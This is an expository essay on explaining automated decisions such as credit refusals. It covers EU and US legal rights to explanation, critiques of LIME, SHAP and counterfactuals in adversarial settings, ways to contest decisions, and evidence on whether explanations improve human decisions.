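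The GDPR mentions a right to "an explanation" only in Recital 71, in its non-binding preamble, so lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have settled much of the dispute. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the company using it relies on it heavily. An agency therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by arguing that it only supplies the score.

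The second judgment was in CK's case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria or C-203/22. It entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (paragraph 66, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, since few people could follow it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

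A company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the protected information to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains.

The words "actually applied" suggest that an explanation must give the real reasons, and a LIME surrogate is hard to describe as the procedure the agency applied. But the Court didn't rule on particular explainers, so companies still don't know which ones a judge would accept. A proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

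Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

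The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for systems listed in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, separate from the chapter on high-risk systems, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. A bank could reply that no credit model counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, so December 2027 is the safer date for an applicant to rely on.

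In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing credit, whether or not a computer made the decision. The reasons must be specific, so a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually list up to four coded reasons, such as card balances too high compared with the credit limits. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets the applicant get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

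| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Fully automated, with serious effects, based on contract or consent | A human's intervention, a chance to give their view, and a right to contest | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Fully automated, with serious effects | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | In force |
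| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on output from most systems listed in Annex III | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Safely from 2 December 2027, arguably since 2 August 2026 |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit | Specific principal reasons | In force |

None of these rules guarantees recourse. A lender can comply with all of them without telling an applicant how to get the loan next time.

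### The case against a general duty to explain

Lawmakers and academics have increasingly favoured a duty to explain automated decisions. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue against extending this duty to every black-box model, because the usual tools produce explanations that are poor guides to action and "insincere-by-design".

In one hypothetical example, a law school selects students by their undergraduate grade average and their score on the law school entrance test. A small neural network makes 6 mistakes on 150 applicants, and a linear model makes 9. The school uses the network and explains its rejections with a straight line that approximates the network's boundary near a typical applicant. An applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, but the network requires at least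 3.4.

The school could fit a separate line for each applicant, as LIME would. But then two rejected applicants who compared their explanations might find that the rule given to one would have admitted the other. Babic and Cohen liken the school to a court clerk who has to explain why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. If everyone who got parole had also worn a blue T-shirt, the lack of a blue T-shirt would have fitted the data equally well.

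This comparison is unfair to LIME because LIME, unlike the clerk, can rerun the decision with different inputs, and so gives little or no weight to a feature that the model ignores. Giving different people different local explanations isn't insincere either, since a curved boundary has different slopes in different places. The charge of insincerity is fairer when an institution presents a local approximation as its rule. Most applicants would mistake the approximation for the rule, because a rejection letter is unlikely to explain how far the approximation applies.

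The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that people need a justification more than a true account of how a decision was made. On this view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the applicant's file, such as a low income, even if it doesn't know what caused the model's output. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but blames the distance between the planes, the second pilot will wrongly predict what the leader does next time, and the planes may crash. Babic and Cohen also describe a judge who cites lack of remorse to give Black defendants longer sentences but never cites it against white defendants. The reason is acceptable in each case, so the discrimination shows only when the cases are compared.

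The reply works for anyone who has to act on the reason they receive, including most rejected applicants. But the decision still needs to be justified. If a bank admitted that it had refused someone because of their race, the applicant would have a sincere explanation and still be owed a different decision.

Babic and Cohen accept that the law can't require judges to report their real motives, because people often don't know them. Simple models don't have this problem, since anyone can trace how the features produced the output. Babic and Cohen don't go as far as banning black boxes, because a ban might reduce accuracy and hold back innovation. They prefer a presumption in favour of interpretable models, which a developer could overcome with evidence that an opaque model suits the task better. For allocating organs and for criminal justice, they think it may be wise to require interpretable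 models even if they are less accurate.

This presumption serves applicants better than a duty to explain, because a readable model gives them a true account of the decision and usually recourse as well. It does less for applicants whose lender overcomes the presumption, and they would still need some way to question the decision.

### When the explainer has something to lose

The law school in Babic and Cohen's example is trying to be honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider institutions that have a reason to slant their explanations. They call a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when a team debugs its own model, and adversarial if interests conflict. A bank that has to explain why it refused an applicant knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it,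 so it has an incentive to choose one that is hard to challenge.

A bank can choose an explanation that suits it without lying, because it controls the explainer, its settings and the background data, and different explainers often disagree about the same decision. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person under a common type of black-box model. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a longer employment record would have led to approval, and leave out that a different age would have done the same.

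Choosing the background data gives the bank even more control over the explanation. In a simple example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues moved almost all of the SHAP credit from one feature to the other by comparing a person with their own group instead of the whole dataset. The bank could use this to hide discrimination. If it compares women only with other women, the common version of SHAP must give sex a score of zero, even if the model marks women down, because everyone in the comparison is the same sex.

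A bank choosing between equally accurate models can also pick the one whose explanations look better. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed for a person who got the same prediction from both. In another test, fewer than half of one person's counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. Two models that work differently should have different explanations, so these differences aren't errors.

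Bordt and colleagues conclude that local explanations can't serve their legal purpose when they are given to people affected by a decision. An explanation helps an applicant contest a bank's decision or do better next time only if it is true. But when the model is complicated, there is no unique true reason that an examiner could check the bank's explanation against. The bank also has little to lose by being selective in what it tells an applicant it may never deal with again.

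A regulator could reduce banks' freedom to choose how they explain decisions by fixing the explainer, its settings and the background data in advance. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone could show that one set of choices was right. A somewhat arbitrary rule might still be worth having because it would stop banks from making these choices case by case, though it wouldn't limit their choice of model.

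An outside examiner must be able to run the model to check whether an explanation has anything to do with it. Bordt and colleagues also think an examiner with this access should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner chooses. They leave open how much of what is legally relevant these tests can establish.

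Even if there is no true reason for a model's decision, narrower questions about it have definite answers, such as whether the model would have approved this person if the utilisation figure had been correct. An applicant needs answers to those questions to contest the decision.

### What it takes to overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what an applicant would have to show. They hold the bank to its own aim, which is to lend to people who will repay, and compare three decisions:

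- The normatively correct decision is to approve anyone who would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve anyone for whom p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the true probability that a person with features x repays, and τ is the threshold that the bank has chosen.
- The actual decision is to approve anyone for whom p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file, either of which may be wrong.

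Four levels of contestability follow, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the evidence shows | Enough to overturn the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about whether this person would repay | Yes |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given this person's true features | Yes |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about this person or someone similar | No |
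| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is wrong for this person or someone similar | No |

Their main example is a real applicant in the German credit data who asked to borrow 1,344. A decision tree refused the request but would have approved one for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight of 0.06, which suggests that asking for more money helps. Most people would find this absurd and assume that the applicant had an excellent case.

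If two people who differ only by 38 in the amount requested should get the same decision, the model is wrong either to refuse the request for 1,344 or to approve one for 1,382. The counterfactual doesn't show which decision is wrong, so the case is weaker than it looks. If the approval is the mistake, the bank should refuse both requests, and the applicant has found an error that would have helped them if they had requested 1,382.

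LIME's weight establishes even less. If a larger loan can never make repayment more likely, and the surrogate fits the model closely enough, the positive weight shows that some of the model's probabilities nearby are wrong. They may be wrong without changing any decision. Freiesleben and colleagues demonstrate this with a model that has one feature, x, and a threshold of 0.5. The true probability of repayment equals x. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise:

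| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The person at 0.20 has a nearby counterfactual at 0.26, but the model was right to refuse them. At 0.60, LIME would estimate a slope of −2 when the true slope is +1, yet the model makes the correct decision for everyone between 0.5 and 0.7.

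Anchors have a similar problem. In this example, "x is between 0.26 and 0.75" is a perfect anchor for approval. Someone who knows that the bank should refuse anyone below 0.5 can tell from this anchor that the model wrongly approves people between 0.26 and 0.5. But the person at 0.55, who receives this anchor, got the right decision.

An applicant who meets a condition that really is sufficient for approval has a much stronger case. The refusal is then wrong whatever the anchor is, so the applicant's argument depends only on proving the condition.

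These results assume that people's expectations about lending are correct, which they often aren't. For instance, a bank may properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently. The results also concern only whether the bank misjudged the risk. The applicant who asked for 1,344 might argue that a bank must treat near-identical people alike, whichever of the two decisions is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside.

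The tree in the example classified 68% of test cases correctly, but 70% of the people in the data were good risks, so a bank that approved everyone would have been right slightly more often. That is a strong objection to using the tree at all, and the applicant couldn't have learned it from any of the three explanations.

### Three stronger kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The applicant who asked for 1,344 could in principle use any of them.

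One is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank repeats its whole procedure with different choices and gets 100 models that all meet its standard for accuracy, of which 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve. If approval is correct, 60 models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 40 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

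probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models approving, share refusing)

This assumes that the data on file are right and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

The formula doesn't show whether most of the models agree with the bank's refusal. It gives 5% whether 95 of the 100 models refuse the applicant or 95 approve and the bank happened to use one of the other five. In the second case, the applicant has a far better argument for a review. Banks should therefore report both the share of models that approve and the share that refuse. Even a unanimous result wouldn't prove the decision correct, because all the models learned from the same data and could share a mistake.

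Another kind of evidence is a wrong entry in the file. Suppose the bank recorded that our applicant had no savings, but the applicant can prove otherwise. If the model approves them once the entry is corrected, the bank must either reverse the refusal or doubt the model it relies on for everyone else. To find such errors, applicants need to see their data and have what Freiesleben and colleagues call "what-if" access, which lets them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

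The remaining kind is relevant evidence that the model never considered. The applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, which has no column in the bank's data. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, with ideal predictions, using more information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. That is a reason to look at the contract, but the theorem is about averages and doesn't show that any particular refusal is wrong. The bank also has to allow for applicants sending only evidence that helps them. Without a model that includes the new information, the two sides have to negotiate, and the applicant has to explain why that information matters.

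Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to submit additional evidence, see their file, and get what-if access. The right to express a point of view is a good basis for submitting evidence. The duty to correct inaccurate data supports access to the file, and the CJEU's suggestion about different data leading to a different result gives some support to what-if access. The claim that people are entitled to know how other models would have judged them is more ambitious, because it would require banks to train many models they never meant to use.

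Freiesleben and colleagues' scheme also relies on the bank wanting to get decisions right. Lenders partly do, because they lose business when they refuse people who would repay. But a bank may still prefer losing one small loan to admitting a fault that affects thousands of decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't solved the adversarial case.

### Repairing counterfactuals

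Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They require only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant who would have been approved if they had asked for 38 more could reasonably demand that someone review the file.

Counterfactuals are most powerful when the complaint is discrimination. If a model would have selected a rejected applicant for an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, they can object that it used race at all, without having to show that it underestimated their ability. Huang and Grote think the race counterfactual should count even if another, such as having an extra year of experience, involves a smaller change.

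Other cases need more context. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, missed out on low-skilled jobs because of personality tests. A counterfactual could show that better test results would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness had affected the results and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs could support this.

Ensuring that people get the counterfactual they need is difficult. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone therefore has to check combinations of changes as well as single ones. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven possible changes to check, and ten give 1,023. A bank that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the damaging one. Counterfactuals are also a less efficient way to find errors in the data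 than simply showing applicants their files. An applicant whose file lists the wrong debt-to-income ratio would discover the error from a counterfactual only if it happened to mention the ratio.

Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose the questions. Each applicant could make a limited number of queries, such as what the decision would have been if they were ten years younger. This takes the choice of explanation away from the bank, which answers part of Bordt and colleagues' objection. It also lets people use what they know about themselves. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he has good reason to think the pattern doesn't apply to him.

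Many people wouldn't know what to ask about a decision that affects them. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with a headache who can't tell which of their habits matters until a doctor asks the right questions. They suggest giving applicants a model card and case workers who understand the model and the law. A model card is a short document about the model's performance and design, and it could also list the features the model relies on most.

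Letting applicants query a model costs money and has other drawbacks. With enough queries, people could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others, so the number has to be limited, but a lower limit makes applicants less likely to find an error. Some people would use the answers to game the model, and those who are already well off may be best able to do so. Some critics would prefer that independent bodies approve models, much as regulators approve medicines. Huang and Grote object that approval alone would give individuals no part in challenging decisions about themselves, but a country could require approval and also let applicants query models.

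Applicants would also have to trust the answers. A bank that computes them privately could run a different model from the one that made the decision, and a single applicant could not tell. An independent examiner with access to the bank's records could check which model was used, so applicants' queries would work best alongside the outside testing that Bordt and colleagues recommend.

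## Explanations judged by whether they improve a task

In the practical view, an explanation is useful only if it helps someone do a task better, such as finding a fault in a bank's model. The bank also has a duty to the applicants it refuses, according to the normative view, and owes them an explanation that is true or that justifies the decision, even if they never act on it.

| | Normative stance | Practical stance |
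|---|---|---|
| Audience | People affected by a decision, and those who act for them | Whoever has the task, often an engineer or a doctor |
| Purpose | To meet an obligation | To do a stated task better |
| Success | The explanation is true, or it justifies the decision | People do the task better with the explanation than without it |
| Failure | A false or misleading account, even if it harms nobody | No improvement, even if every score is correct |

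The same chart can fail as an account of the model and succeed as a debugging aid. Suppose a LIME chart wrongly attributes a refusal to the branch where the person applied, and an engineer who then checks the branch's records finds that staff there entered hundreds of incomes in the wrong currency. A SHAP chart could be exactly right and still add nothing to what the engineer already knew from the error rates. But one lucky find is weak evidence for LIME, because an engineer who checked branches at random would also find some bad records. A defender of LIME has to show that its charts lead engineers to faults more often than methods that take less effort.

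### Developers and users

*Explain to Question not to Justify* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) divides research on explanations into two cultures, BLUE (responsiBle models, Legal issues, trUst and Ethics) and RED (Research, Exploration and Debugging). The names also come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find its weaknesses.

BLUE explanations are for customers, patients and other users, who mostly read them once the model is in operation. They usually have little technical background, so the explanations have to be simple. RED explanations are for developers and researchers, who mostly use them during training. These explanations can be complicated, but they should be faithful to the model and the data and help the developer decide what to do next.

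BLUE concerns dominated the highly cited 2023 surveys that Biecek and Samek examined, and they think this holds back better debugging tools. For example, reviewers often want a study with ordinary users before they accept a new method, even if only developers would ever see its output. Such a study could be misleading, as could testing an explanation meant for expert radiologists on inexperienced medical students.

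A developer can also use several explanations together. Biecek and Samek show this with a model that estimates the value of football players. A player's Shapley value for age shows how much age contributed to his estimated price. A second plot shows how the estimate would change if he were older or younger, which the Shapley value leaves out. Two more plots show how much the model relies on age in general and how many players of each age are in the data. Each chart gives a developer information the others lack, though a lay reader might find four charts worse than one.

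"Explain to Question not to Justify" replies to Rudin that her case against explaining black boxes applies to BLUE uses, in which an explanation can disguise or excuse a model that doesn't work. The paper argues that developers should question every model they build for important decisions, including supposedly transparent ones, since even ten parameters can make a model hard to analyse. This is a fair answer to the charge that explanations mislead the public, but it doesn't give a bank any reason to prefer a black box when a readable model is just as accurate.

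The RED and BLUE division is based on who reads the explanation, so it only partly matches the one between practical and normative stances. A doctor is a user of a model but may want its explanations only to make better diagnoses. A regulator's inspector has technical skills and looks for faults, but does so because the public is owed a lawful system. Biecek and Samek apply a practical standard to both cultures, arguing that a method is good if it has a measurable benefit, which may differ for a patient, a radiologist and a developer.

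### Using imperfect tools

In the Mindful Modeler post, Molnar defends explanations on similar grounds against "explainability perfectionism". A perfectionist might refuse to use SHAP because nobody has established what a perfect attribution would look like. Molnar accepts many of these criticisms as guidance for research, but thinks people who apply them strictly will never get anything done. The post describes a former colleague, a statistical consultant who kept adding requirements to each proposed analysis until he was listing problems nobody could solve.

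Molnar also recalls getting a shock after touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, and still thinks toasters do more good than harm. Explainers should be judged the same way, by whether they do more good than harm overall, so a paper showing that an explainer can mislead in some situation isn't enough reason to abandon it.

The benefit of an explanation method is harder to see than that of a toaster. Molnar concedes that the net benefit of these methods is "quite unfeasible to show", since this would take a representative sample of all their real uses and a way to measure success. Molnar's post relies on experience instead. When Molnar used one method to rank features, another to plot their effects and SHAP to explain predictions, the results were usually consistent. The data scientists studied by Krishna and colleagues did encounter conflicts, but they were comparing methods that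 explain the same single prediction, where there is more room for disagreement.

A team can decide whether to use a tool without settling the question for the whole field, however. For example, it could give half its engineers SHAP charts and the other half only the usual error reports, then count the faults each half finds in a week to see whether the charts help with that task.

### Who gets explanations, and whether anyone checks that they help

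The best-known evidence that companies mostly use explanations internally is now several years old. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools, and most of them said they struggled to debug poor performance. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations or planned to. Engineers and data scientists were by far the most common audience for explanations, and they mainly used local explanations to check models before release.

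One company helped lenders assess credit risk. Before a model went into use, risk analysts used its Shapley values to check whether it relied on the same features a person would. The company hoped to eventually show explanations to the people affected, but hadn't done so yet. Another company analysed video of drivers' faces and found that its detector for raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile.

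Organisations gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. The explanations often conflicted with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Some kinds took too long to compute, and others could reveal private data. An engineer can tolerate all of these problems, and may even be looking for conflicts with expert opinion.

These interviews took place before 2020, so they predate the EU's AI Act and the court judgments on credit scoring. The sample also favoured internal uses. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, and about half of the people interviewed there were researchers or engineers. Krishna and colleagues' interviews from 2022 confirm that data scientists kept using these tools, but they covered only data scientists, so they can't show whether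 applicants had started to receive explanations too.

Bhatt and colleagues also list how organisations judged their explanations in eight uses, including loans, insurance, healthcare and content moderation. None of the criteria measured whether anyone did their job better. For explanations given to loan officers, the criterion was completeness, meaning that the scores add up correctly. SHAP guarantees this, so it would meet the criterion even if every loan officer ignored it. The interviews suggest that organisations chose such criteria because they had no framework for deciding why they wanted an explanation. At one organisation, explainability had sometimes become a formality.

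Recent medical research has the same gap. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that no study using SHAP, LIME or similar methods had thoroughly validated its explanations with clinicians. The studies generally didn't test whether explanations changed decisions, made diagnoses more accurate or benefited patients. Two studies compared a model with clinicians or expert judgement, but neither used explanations.

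### What an explanation can add

Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to measure an explanation's benefit. They want anyone who introduces an explanation method to say which task it should improve and to describe that task as a decision problem. A person chooses an action *a* without being sure of the state *s*, the fact that determines how good the action will turn out to be. A utility function *u(a, s)* scores each combination of action and state. The person may see evidence such as the features *x*, the model's prediction *ŷ* and an explanation *z*.

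Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy scores a fixed amount, ε. The expected score of a biopsy is therefore *p*, the probability of disease, so the doctor should order one whenever *p* is greater than ε.

As an invented example, suppose ε is 0.5 and 30 out of 100 patients have the disease. X-rays show a shadow in 30 patients, 24 of whom have the disease, and no shadow in the other 70, 6 of whom have it. Without X-rays, the best policy is to biopsy no one, which scores 0.5 per patient. With X-rays, the best policy is to biopsy everyone with a shadow, which scores 24 for the diseases found and 35 for the 70 patients not biopsied, or 0.59 per patient. The X-rays are therefore worth 0.09 per patient.

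Now add a model that predicts the disease from the X-ray, and a heatmap that explains the prediction. Hullman and colleagues prove that the heatmap is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner, someone who knows how often each kind of evidence goes with the disease and always picks the action with the highest expected score. A program computes the heatmap from the X-ray and the prediction, so anyone who has both could in principle work out the heatmap as well. In symbols,

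p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

The probability of disease stays the same, so the best action and the score of 0.59 do too. The prediction is useless to this reasoner because it too depends only on the X-ray. The proof assumes the explanation isn't random, but LIME's random sampling wouldn't help either, since it is unrelated to whether the patient is ill.

This result concerns only a fact about the patient, but an engineer is often unsure about the model, for example whether it would still refuse an applicant from a different branch. SHAP calculates its scores by running the model on other inputs, so the scores can contain information about the model that a single input and its output don't. With the two-condition loan rule, an approval alone left eight possible models, and the SHAP scores ruled out all but one. Even an ideal reasoner would learn from those scores, unless they could run the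 model themselves.

Real doctors are also far from ideal. They may take in less than the X-ray shows, for instance by overlooking a faint shadow at the end of a long shift, and a heatmap can draw their attention to it. Or they may know the probabilities but choose badly because they have too little time. Hullman and colleagues suggest that these doctors could compare the highlighted areas with their own knowledge, estimate the probability *q* that the model is right, and combine the two opinions:

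final judgement = (1 − q) × own judgement + q × model's prediction

This works only if sensible-looking explanations tend to go with correct predictions. If an explainer produces a plausible heatmap whether the model is right or wrong, the doctor will raise *q* when they shouldn't. A person who doesn't know how the evidence relates to the disease can't make the comparison, and would benefit only from an explanation that gives something like the probability that the model is right.

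Hullman and colleagues define three values to measure. To continue the invented example, suppose a tired doctor overlooks 10 of the 30 shadows, 8 of them in patients with the disease, and scores 0.56. With heatmaps, the doctor notices half of those 10 shadows and scores 0.575.

| Value | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | An ideal reasoner with the features, against one without them | 0.59 − 0.50 = 0.09 |
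| Potential human-complementary | An ideal reasoner with the doctor's judgement and the features, against one with the judgement alone | 0.59 − 0.56 = 0.03 |
| Behavioural | Real doctors with the explanation, against real doctors without it | 0.575 − 0.56 = 0.015 |

Researchers can calculate the first two values before recruiting anyone to use the explanations. If either is close to zero, even a perfect explanation could barely improve decisions, and an experiment that found little benefit would show only that they had picked the wrong task. Researchers need a controlled experiment to measure the behavioural value, which can be negative because an explanation can make people's decisions worse.

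The theoretic value of an explanation doesn't depend on the explanation, so it is the same for SHAP, LIME and a heatmap of random patches. The first two values show how much performance on the task could improve, but only the experiment shows whether a particular explainer improves it.

Hullman and colleagues built a real version of the medical task from hospital records with chest X-rays, using heart dysfunction, as measured by two blood tests, as the disease. Nearly every X-ray is unique, so a reasoner who treated each one as its own category would appear to know every diagnosis. To avoid this, they grouped similar X-rays and checked that the reasoner did about as well on patients held back from the calculation. The X-rays raised the ideal reasoner's score by about 0.12, roughly 25% of the score without them, which leaves reasonable room for explanations to help. But the "human" decisions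 came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so these figures are weak evidence of how much real doctors would gain.

An example with house prices shows why the second value matters. Knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points, but by only 9 points when the reasoner already had a human's estimate of the price. The human estimates already contained much of what the features could add, so explaining those features would help less than the first figure suggests.

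### Do explanations improve decisions?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone and how well they did together. The analysis covers 106 experiments from 74 papers. Its figure of 370 is the number of effect sizes, because many experiments had several conditions or measures. (Hullman and colleagues mistakenly give it as the number of studies.)

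On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explaining the AI system's advice made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might want to put less effort into explanations and more into studying which tasks suit people and AI and how to divide the work between them.

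The second comparison is harder to pass, and it matters if a company could let the AI decide alone. In one experiment from the analysis, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and the two together with 69%. An explanation that raised the joint figure to 71% would have improved people's decisions, but the AI alone would still have been more accurate. When the same design was used with photographs of birds, people were more accurate than the AI (81% against 73%), and the two together reached 90%.

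The lack of an average effect is only weak evidence that explanations don't matter. The experiments varied widely, and the analysis compared experiments with explanations to separate experiments without them, so the two groups may have differed in many other ways. Explanations could also help in some conditions and do harm in others.

A reanalysis of the same data suggests this may have happened. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where participants found out the correct answer after each case.

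| Condition | Effect sizes | Performance compared with the better of human or AI alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Feedback made no clear difference in conditions without explanations. Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly if people can use feedback to learn when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the positive estimate rests on only 24 effect sizes, and the true effect could easily be zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so some other difference between the studies may explain the result.

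If feedback does matter, engineers are well placed to benefit. An engineer who tests an explanation directly finds out within minutes whether it was misleading, and over time can learn which kinds of chart to ignore. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether the people they refused would have repaid.

More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, and this time the gain was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). Among the 171 effect sizes that included the AI alone, people with AI still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

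Vaccaro and colleagues describe the result for explanations as exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may have differed in other ways from studies without them. The AI presumably wrote most of the explanations as text, so the result may not apply to LIME or SHAP scores.

A better experiment would give everyone the same AI predictions and only some people the explanations. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial from September 2026, recommends this design and recommends that researchers record errors caught, good advice accepted, bad advice rejected, time, and workload. Time and workload are easy to forget, but if a heatmap improves a doctor's accuracy slightly and doubles the time per patient, a hospital might do better to have a second doctor check the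 difficult cases.

### Validating the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also judge explanations by what they achieve. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to win doctors' trust, make models transparent or reduce bias, as supporters hope they will. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve these goals, and warn against requiring explanations before hospitals can use a model.

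Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data, while external validation tests it on patients from elsewhere. If a hospital wants to know whether a model misses more cancers in women than in men, counting the missed cancers in each group would be faster and more reliable than reading a thousand heatmaps.

But someone has to think of comparing men and women first, and some faults don't appear in the accuracy figures. The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk could have passed an external validation, because its predictions would be accurate at any hospital that treated those patients aggressively. An explanation showing that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk might have led a doctor to ask why. A trial that followed patients after the hospital started using the model might also have raised the question, but some patients might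 have been harmed by then.

Ghassemi and colleagues argue against using current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. They advocate validation "in the absence of suitable explainability methods", which leaves room for better methods in future. Their argument also doesn't apply to a developer who uses explanations to decide what to validate.

The opposing view is still common in medicine. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a June 2026 study with cardiovascular professionals, assumes that clinicians must be able to understand and verify the logic behind a model's predictions, and calls the lack of explanations a main barrier to adoption. Explanations might persuade doctors to use an accurate model that they would otherwise ignore, which would benefit patients. But explanations could also persuade doctors to use a bad model, so a hospital would still need the validation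 results first.

### Whose task counts

People who take the practical stance can judge an explanation only after someone has chosen the task and decided how to score it. An earlier version of Hullman and colleagues' invented biopsy example used different scores: 0 for a biopsy that finds the disease, −100 for a biopsy on a healthy patient and −10 for no biopsy. With those scores, a biopsy is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 0.9. Even a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability only to 0.8, so the doctor would never order a biopsy, and neither the X-ray nor any explanation of it would improve the decision.

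Neither version counts skipping the biopsy as worse for a sick patient than for a healthy one. Many patients would object, but they usually don't design the evaluation.

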